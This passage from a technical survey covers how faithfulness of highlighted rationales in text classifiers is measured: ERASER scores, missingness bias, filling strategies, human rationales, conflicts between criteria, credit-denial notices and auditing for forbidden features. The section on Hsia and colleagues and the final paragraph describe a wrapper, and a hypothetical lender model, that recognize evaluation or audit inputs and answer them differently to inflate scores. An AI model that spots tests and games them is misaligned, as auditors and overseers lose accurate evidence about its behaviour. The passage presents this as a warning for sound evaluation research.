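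Brinner and Zarrieß tested each part of the objective on film reviews with a BERT classifier. They deleted the highest-ranked 5% of words, then 10%, and so on up to 95%, and averaged the drop in the probability of the correct label. The average drop was 0.518 with the full objective and 0.304 without the complement term. Leaving out that term also reduced agreement with human rationales, from an F1 score of 0.473 to 0.396.

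The smoothness penalty favours readable phrases, and removing it made the deletions slightly more damaging. The average fall rose to 0.535, but agreement dropped to 0.447. A method based on sampling Shapley values reached an average fall of 0.728. It adds words one at a time and scores each by how much the output changes, which is close to what this test measures.

Because the classifier stays fixed, it can't learn to read a code from the mask. But it learned from complete reviews and may respond unpredictably to texts full of padding. A low score on the complement shows only that this classifier no longer detects evidence for the class, which another model might still detect. The search is also slow, taking two to three minutes per text.

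### Selecting what the network uses

*Breaking Free from MMI* changes what the selector learns from. MMI stands for maximum mutual information, the usual objective of choosing a rationale that reveals as much as possible about the label. Once the selector has found one piece of evidence, adding a second improves this objective very little.

The paper instead rewards rationales to which the predictor responds strongly. The predictor turns its input into a vector, called a representation, before choosing a label. A trained network responds mainly to inputs that resemble what it has learned to use, and other inputs tend to produce short vectors. The predictor still minimizes cross-entropy, but the selector minimizes

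−log ‖Enc(z)‖,

where Enc(z) is the representation of the rationale and the bars denote its length. Separate penalties keep the rationale to a target size and limit its breaks.

In the paper's test with marked and random words, accuracy rose more slowly as the number of marked words grew, but the length of the representation increased faster. A second piece of evidence can therefore add substantially to the reward even when the first already determines the label.

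The table gives F1 scores for agreement with human rationales when each method selected about 15% of the text.

| Dataset | Mutual information | Representation length | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer, appearance | 66.5 | 72.7 | 75.2 |
| Beer, aroma | 65.8 | 68.7 | 71.3 |
| Hotel, service | 46.8 | 48.6 | 49.5 |
| Hotel, cleanliness | 35.6 | 39.8 | 40.4 |

With representation length alone, the selector also picked more of the words marked by annotators on all four datasets. For beer appearance, the share of marked words it picked rose from 59.7% to 65.3%. If the annotators marked all the evidence, less of it stayed outside the rationale.

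However, this method doesn't target necessity. Its loss doesn't use a prediction from the complement, and once the rationale reaches its target size, any further evidence stays outside. Vector length also isn't tied to a particular label, so in a mixed review, words that support the opposite verdict could lengthen the vector too.

*Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?* (2024) does consider the text left after selection. It selects parts whose removal changes the label probabilities given the remaining text. It argues that removing noise, or a feature that merely correlates with the label, leaves those probabilities unchanged, while removing a real cause changes them. On six datasets, this method improved agreement with human rationales by up to 10.4% over several recent methods.

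Redundant evidence is a problem for this argument. Removing either sentence of praise from the film review leaves the verdict just as certain, so each sentence looks like noise on its own. The criterion rewards the selector only for removing both, which is impossible with a limit of one sentence.

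## How are sufficiency and necessity measured, and which should count?

To score a finished rationale, researchers usually delete it to test necessity, or delete everything else to test sufficiency, and measure how far the model's confidence falls. The two tests often favour different rationales. Some of this disagreement comes from how models react to text with parts missing, but some would remain even if the tests worked perfectly.

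### The two ERASER scores

DeYoung and colleagues turned these tests into a pair of scores that many later papers use. Let ŷ be the class that the model predicts from the full text x, and let p be the model's probability for a class. For a rationale z with complement zᶜ,

comprehensiveness = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | zᶜ) and sufficiency = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | z).

Both scores measure a fall in confidence, so a good rationale has high comprehensiveness and, confusingly, low sufficiency.

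Suppose a model assigns a 0.95 probability that the film review with two sentences of praise is positive. The probability is 0.93 when the model reads only "The acting is superb", and 0.94 when it reads everything except that sentence. The sufficiency score is 0.02, which is very good, and the comprehensiveness score is 0.01, which is very bad. Both scores are right, because the sentence is enough for the prediction but the model doesn't need it. If the rationale contains both sentences of praise and the model assigns a probability of 0.50 from the rest of the review, comprehensiveness rises to 0.45.

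Tools such as LIME rank words instead of selecting them. ERASER turns a ranking into a rationale by keeping the top-ranked words, as many as human rationales contain on average in that dataset. Alternatively, it tests the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and averages the results.

The averaged score can show whether a method has found the second reason. For example, a 100-word review might contain two sentences of praise, each five words long. One method ranks the words of the first sentence highest, followed by those of the second. If deleting the top word has no effect, deleting the top 5% lowers confidence by 0.01, and each of the three deletions of 10% or more removes both sentences and lowers it by 0.45, the average over the five tests is 0.27. Another method also ranks the first sentence highest but puts the second in the bottom half, so no test deletes the second sentence and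 the average is only 0.008. The two methods would have similar sufficiency scores.

DeYoung and colleagues applied the averaged scores to one model per dataset. These are the results for their BERT-based models on film reviews and on checking claims against a passage.

| Words ranked by | Movies, comprehensiveness | Movies, sufficiency | FEVER, comprehensiveness | FEVER, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
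| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.037 | 0.122 |
| Gradients | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.059 | 0.136 |
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.212 | 0.014 |
| Random order | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.034 | 0.122 |

We need the random order to interpret the other rows. On FEVER, for example, random words do as well as the words attention selects, which have a sufficiency score of 0.122. Scores can also be negative. BoolQ's articles were too long for BERT, so DeYoung and colleagues used a model without it. LIME's sufficiency on BoolQ was −0.154, which means the model was more confident when it read only the selected words.

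The benchmark doesn't apply these scores to select-then-predict systems, because DeYoung and colleagues already considered such systems faithful. They only compared those systems' rationales with human ones. A sufficiency score would reveal little about the predictor, which sees only the rationale. Comprehensiveness could still show whether the system would make the same prediction from the text it left out.

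The exemption also assumes that the predictor uses the words it receives. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, trained another network to predict such systems' decisions from the mask alone, without the words. For the 2016 design on IMDB film reviews, it scored 69.1, compared with 50 for guessing. The design allows the predictor to read the mask, though this result doesn't prove that it did.

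Human annotations may also be incomplete. Most of ERASER's annotators marked enough text to justify a label, but not necessarily all the text that supports it. DeYoung and colleagues therefore collected exhaustive markings for the Movies test set and for parts of BoolQ and Evidence Inference. On those texts, the share of marked words that a method finds directly measures how complete its rationale is by human standards.

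### Models react strangely to cut-up text

If a model trained only on whole reviews becomes less confident when half the words are removed, we can't tell whether the drop comes from the lost evidence or from the input being unlike its training data.

*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows a brain scan that a classifier correctly labels "tumor". Blacking out irrelevant parts of the scan changes the label to "healthy", although the tumour is still visible. Blacking out parts of scans systematically pushes this classifier towards "healthy". This bias makes almost any removed region look necessary and almost any kept region look insufficient when the scan is labelled "tumor", and does the opposite when it is labelled "healthy".

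A developer could exploit these reactions deliberately. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) built a wrapper around an existing classifier. A second network, the detector, classifies each input as a whole text, a rationale or a complement, and predicts the class that a rationale or complement belongs to. The wrapper sends whole texts to the original classifier. It outputs complete confidence in the predicted class for a rationale and zero confidence in it for a complement.

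With attention-based rationales for film reviews, comprehensiveness rose from 0.18 to 0.89 while the classifier's accuracy and the highlighted words stayed the same. Averaged across four ways of choosing words, comprehensiveness rose by 0.59 on Movies and 0.63 on BoolQ, and sufficiency improved by 0.05 and 0.20 respectively. Hsia and colleagues reverse the sign of ERASER's sufficiency score, so higher values are better in their tables. They print identical figures for random words on the two datasets, so one set is probably a copying error. Without the random words, the average improvement in sufficiency on Movies is less than 0.01. There was little room for improvement because the classifier was already about as confident on the rationales as on the full reviews.

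On Movies, the detector identified between 85% and 94% of inputs correctly, depending on how the words were chosen. On two other datasets, its mistakes with whole texts lowered the classifier's F1 score by up to 1.5 points. Hsia and colleagues also obtained high scores from EVAL-X, the evaluator trained on random selections, by highlighting the words most typical of the label the classifier had already predicted.

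The wrapper doesn't show that existing scores are inflated, since such a detector has to be built deliberately. A company that trains its own model and reports its own scores could use it, but a researcher comparing LIME with gradients on someone else's classifier couldn't, because it requires control over the model.

### Retraining, and what the gaps reveal

One remedy is to train a new model on inputs with parts removed, so that such inputs are no longer unfamiliar. An earlier method for images, called ROAR, deletes the highest-ranked pixels from every picture, retrains the classifier and measures how far its accuracy falls. But the retrained classifier is not the model we wanted to explain, and it can learn to predict the label from the pattern of deleted pixels.

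Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, illustrate this with a classifier that predicts whether an object is on the left or the right. A good explanation marks the object, so the test deletes it. If this leaves a blank patch on the left, the retrained classifier uses the patch to predict "left". Accuracy doesn't fall, so the explanation scores badly even though it marked the correct pixels.

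Write X′ for the picture after deletion and filling, M for the mask and Y for the label. Then

I(X′; Y) = I(X′; Y | M) + I(M; Y) − I(M; Y | X′).

The left side determines how accurate the retrained classifier can be. The test is supposed to measure the first term on the right, which is what the remaining pixels reveal beyond the mask. The second term is what the mask alone reveals. If every gap has the same colour, anyone can work out the mask from the picture, so the last term is zero and doesn't offset the second.

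The leak can be large. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, a network given only one explanation method's masks, with no pixel values, reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network given the full pictures.

Rong and colleagues made the gaps harder to spot by filling each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, plus a little random noise to hide the pattern. Direct neighbours had a weight of 1/6 and diagonal ones 1/12. They then ranked eight explanation methods twice, once by deleting the most important pixels first, which resembles a test of comprehensiveness, and once by deleting the least important first, which resembles a test of sufficiency. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.01 with a single fill colour and 0.61 with the new filling.

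Much of the apparent conflict between necessity and sufficiency therefore came from the filling. The new filling also made retraining largely unnecessary, since the rankings with and without retraining had correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 in the two deletion orders. Some disagreement remained, and Rong and colleagues note that perfect agreement may not be desirable, because a method can be good at one task and not the other.

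Words have no equivalent of a neighbouring pixel's colour, so this filling doesn't transfer to text. Some methods instead average a model's output over plausible replacement words, which requires many more predictions.

### Correcting the outputs

Sridhar and colleagues leave both the model and the filling alone and correct the model's outputs. They delete random parts of many inputs and record the model's raw score for each class. Then they fit a linear correction,

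new scores = W × old scores + b,

so that the corrected prediction for a damaged input matches the original prediction for the intact one as closely as possible. With two classes, the correction has only six adjustable numbers. Because the fitting problem is convex, training can't get stuck in a solution that is only locally best.

They measure the bias as the KL divergence between how often the model predicts each class for damaged inputs and for intact ones. On chest X-rays, the correction reduced it from 0.170 to 0.009, while retraining reduced it to 0.027. On brain scans, retraining did better, though the correction also improved the sufficiency scores of LIME and SHAP, a tool based on Shapley values.

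This is an easy way to correct a general tilt towards one class, but it can't restore information that the model's scores have lost. It uses only those scores, so two damaged scans with the same scores get the same correction, whatever is missing from each. The bias measure can also miss errors. If half of the scans have tumours and the model gets every damaged scan wrong, the class frequencies still match and the measured bias is zero.

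The results also don't establish that the correction improves tests of necessity. Sridhar and colleagues report that the corrected model is less sensitive to the removal of its most important features, and they count this as robustness. Under ERASER, lower sensitivity to that removal means a worse comprehensiveness score.

### Human rationales get uneven scores

*Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) tested whether human rationales, the words people mark as justifying a label, score well. It used six datasets and four kinds of model, from logistic regression to RoBERTa, a pretrained language model similar to BERT. RoBERTa was the most accurate, but human rationales were less sufficient for it than for the two simplest models on five of the six datasets.

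Sometimes the annotator is at fault. In one Wikipedia comment containing two personal attacks, the annotator marked only the first. Keeping only the marked words left the model's confidence unchanged, and deleting them lowered it by 0.001. In another case, the claim gave the year an album came out, and the marked passage gave the release date but not the album's title. When the model read only that passage, its confidence fell by 0.995.

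In other cases the model's habits distort the score. A model that assumes comments are harmless will call an empty text harmless. For a polite comment, an empty rationale then looks almost perfectly sufficient. Carton and colleagues therefore compare each score with the fall in confidence when the model receives no text at all:

D = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | empty text).

With ERASER's sign convention, their normalized scores are 1 − sufficiency/D and comprehensiveness/D, and higher is better for both. If the model gives an empty text a 0.50 probability of being a positive review, D is 0.45 for our film review. The acting sentence then has a normalized sufficiency of 0.96 and a normalized comprehensiveness of 0.02. Normalizing removes the distortion from the model's default answer, but the gap between the two scores remains. It should remain, because the second sentence of praise is outside the rationale.

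A model's confidence can also fall without its accuracy falling. On MultiRC, RoBERTa's confidence fell by an average of 0.15 when it read only the human rationales, but its accuracy rose.

Carton and colleagues also propose a test that distinguishes redundant evidence from irrelevant words. They move random words from the rationale to the complement, a few more each time, and measure how quickly each normalized score falls.

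| What the rationale contains | Sufficiency falls | Comprehensiveness falls |
|---|---|---|
| Several reasons, each enough alone | slowly | fast |
| Many irrelevant words | slowly | slowly |
| Parts that work only together | fast | slowly |
| Little besides useful words | fast | fast |

If a rationale contains both sentences of praise, moving one out leaves the rationale sufficient, but the text outside it now reveals the verdict. Human rationales for film reviews and personal attacks showed this kind of redundancy. In tasks that compare a passage with a question or claim, words depended more on each other. Redundancy is therefore common in the kind of classification task that researchers often use to test rationales.

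### A sufficient rationale may not help training

Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, asked whether the sufficiency score predicts how much a model gains from human rationales. They used six datasets and four language models about the size of BERT. An extra loss term in training pushed each model's attention towards the marked words.

This helped on about half of the 14 task versions, depending on the model. BERT gained most in recognizing arguments on unfamiliar topics, where its F1 score rose by 14%. As we might expect, rationales that were more sufficient by themselves tended to help BERT more (correlation −0.49), but with only six data points this could easily be chance. The correlation was weak or absent for the other models.

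For individual texts, Kamp and colleagues found the opposite of what they had expected. They compared the 10% of texts where the rationale fell furthest short of the full text with the 10% where it did best relative to the full text. On the task where attention training helped BERT most, the trained model was right 62 percentage points more often on the first group than on the second. They conclude that the score measures what the surrounding words contribute, and suggest renaming it "contextual impact".

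Part of that result follows from arithmetic, because they calculate the score from the probability of the correct label. Suppose the rationale alone gives that label a probability of 0.6 in two reviews, while the full text gives it 0.9 in the first and 0.2 in the second. Subtracting the rationale's probability from the full text's gives scores of 0.3 and −0.4, and the model classifies only the first review correctly. Texts that a model classifies correctly therefore tend to have higher scores, whatever their rationales are like.

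The study is still a useful warning against treating the sufficiency score as a general measure of quality, because a rationale that accurately shows what one model needs can be a poor guide for training another.

### Exact scores can still disagree

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that the two ERASER scores can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Their example is a small function of four yes-or-no features, so there is no estimation error. All four features equal 1, and removing a feature sets it to 0. Each explanation names two features. Scaled to probabilities, the function outputs 1 when all four features are present.

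| Features named | Output from these two alone | Output without them | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

Features 2 and 3 have the best sufficiency score, and features 3 and 4 have the best comprehensiveness score. The scores conflict even though adding a feature never lowers the function's output. This happens because sufficiency depends on the output for the kept features and comprehensiveness depends on the output for the rest, and a model can combine these outputs in many ways.

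A third measure, called infidelity, favours features 1 and 2, the worst pair on both ERASER scores. It checks whether an explanation predicts the effect of a perturbation, in this example removing one feature at a time. Removing feature 1 alone lowers the output by 0.60, far more than removing any other feature does.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that sufficiency and necessity measures test different claims about a model, so they are neither competing definitions of faithfulness nor better and worse ways to measure a single quantity. In their view, an explanation is faithful if its claim about the model is accurate, but a highlighted passage could mean "these words are enough" or "the prediction depends on these words". The faithfulness requirement is incomplete until someone chooses which claim is meant. An evaluator also has to choose what replaces the missing parts and how to combine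 the results of many tests.

In the image experiments of Rong and colleagues, much of the disagreement came from faulty measurement, which limits the scope of this argument. Shanklin and colleagues accept that the choice of filling may sometimes be a question of measurement. But better filling can't remove a disagreement like the one in the four-feature example.

Sarpong and Commey (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of methods that give each feature a score. They find that all of these methods depend on assumptions and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting those assumptions.

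### Explaining a refusal of credit

American credit law illustrates the choice. A lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant the principal reasons. Under the official interpretation, these must be factors the lender actually considered, and the lender may omit "no factor that was a principal reason". The interpretation doesn't require the lender to explain how each factor affected the decision.

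Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to choose the reasons when a machine-learning model makes the decision. They compare the applicant with an approved reference profile, use the Shapley value to divide the difference in risk among the factors, and name the factors with the largest shares.

Shanklin and colleagues test this procedure on an invented applicant. A short credit history and high use of existing credit add 4 points of risk, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit applications add 2.5. The Shapley value gives 2 points to each of the two interacting factors, so a notice that lists two reasons names late payments and recent applications. Yet correcting either interacting factor would remove 4 points, more than correcting either of the named ones. If the record of credit use is wrong, the notice gives the applicant no reason to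 check it.

Applying the two ERASER scores to the same example, with risk points in place of probabilities, gives the following results.

| Reasons named | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments and recent applications | 4.0 | 5.5 |
| Short history and high credit use | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| Short history and late payments | 6.5 | 7.0 |

The notice that scores best on sufficiency is the same one the bank's procedure produces. Two notices tie for best on comprehensiveness, one listing short history and late payments and the other listing high credit use and late payments, because correcting either pair removes 7 of the 9.5 points. A notice chosen for comprehensiveness is more useful to an applicant who wants to know what to fix.

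When a penalty applies if either of two factors is bad, and both are, the factors work like the inputs of the OR classifier. A notice that names only one factor is sufficient to explain the penalty, but the applicant could spend a year correcting that factor and incur the same penalty again. The applicant therefore needs a notice that gives both reasons and explains that either one triggers the penalty.

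The choice of reference profile also matters. The bank's researchers illustrate their method with a strong applicant, whose values are at the favourable 75th percentile. Shanklin and colleagues prefer someone who only just qualifies, because the notice should tell applicants where they fell short of approval. One example method in the official interpretation also compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. Shanklin and colleagues find no equally clear answer for interacting factors, where the law leaves the method open and the purposes of the notice support different answers.

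### What readers think a highlight means

In the credit example, part of the missing claim comes from the law, but elsewhere readers supply it themselves. According to Jacovi and Goldberg, people who see highlighted text may think that the model summarized the text and then decided from the summary, or that it decided first and then looked for evidence to justify its decision.

The second interpretation requires little more than sufficiency, because someone who justifies a verdict can give one good reason without denying that there are others. A summary, however, has to include everything important, so a reader who sees only "The acting is superb" will assume the review contained no other strong opinion.

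A rationale with a high comprehensiveness score can still be a poor summary. Suppose the film review also complains about the ending, which a summary should mention. If the rationale contains all the praise but omits the complaint, the complement is mostly negative, so the model's confidence in "positive" falls further and the comprehensiveness score goes up.

Jacovi and Goldberg also list what people do with highlights, and those uses require different claims. A person disputing a decision might object that the model wrongly ignored a passage, which makes sense only if the unmarked text had no influence. The person might instead argue that the marked text should have led to another verdict, which requires only that the marked text be enough for the model's verdict. A developer looking for a bug needs to know whether the model used the wrong text or used the right text incorrectly. If the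 highlight shows only one of two parts that the model used, the developer may fix how the model handles that part and find that the error remains.

### One passage or all the evidence

Someone checking a factual claim usually needs only one sufficient passage. If a sentence in an encyclopedia article gives an album's release date, the reader can compare that date with the claim without seeing the three other sentences that repeat it. A low comprehensiveness score is not a concern here. The passage must make sense by itself, though, and the one without the album's title did not. The reader also assumes that the rest of the article doesn't contradict the passage, which ERASER's sufficiency score doesn't test.

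A radiologist looking for every haemorrhage needs all the evidence. In the CT scans described earlier, one haemorrhage can be enough for the network's diagnosis while the others still need treatment. A moderator who wants to tell a writer which remarks were unacceptable also needs all the evidence. For these uses, comprehensiveness should count for more than sufficiency, though it measures only what the model can detect. If the network misses a small haemorrhage, leaving it out of the explanation won't lower the score. Comparing the explanation with exhaustive expert markings is the better test of whether anything is missing.

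Neither the sufficiency score nor the necessity score is enough to audit a model for use of a forbidden feature. Suppose a lender is allowed to consider an applicant's income but not their district. An approved applicant has a high income and lives in a favoured district. The explanation names only income, and removing a feature sets it to 0.

- If the model approves anyone with a high income or a favoured address, income alone preserves the approval, so the explanation has a perfect sufficiency score. Its comprehensiveness is zero, because the address alone would also have led to approval.
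- If the model approves only people with both, removing income reverses the decision, so the explanation has a perfect comprehensiveness score. Its sufficiency is as bad as possible, because income alone isn't enough.

In each case, one of the two scores is perfect for an explanation that omits the forbidden feature. An auditor who sees both scores would notice that something is missing, but wouldn't know what. A more direct test is to change the district and see whether the decision changes, using both the applicant's real income and a lower one. Changing the district reverses the decision only under the second rule when the income is real, and only under the first when it is lower.

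The auditor should also use realistic values for these changes and test many applicants. A lender could train a model to recognize applications with blank fields and treat them differently, as Hsia and colleagues' wrapper did with cut-up reviews. A test application that looks like any other is much harder to recognize.
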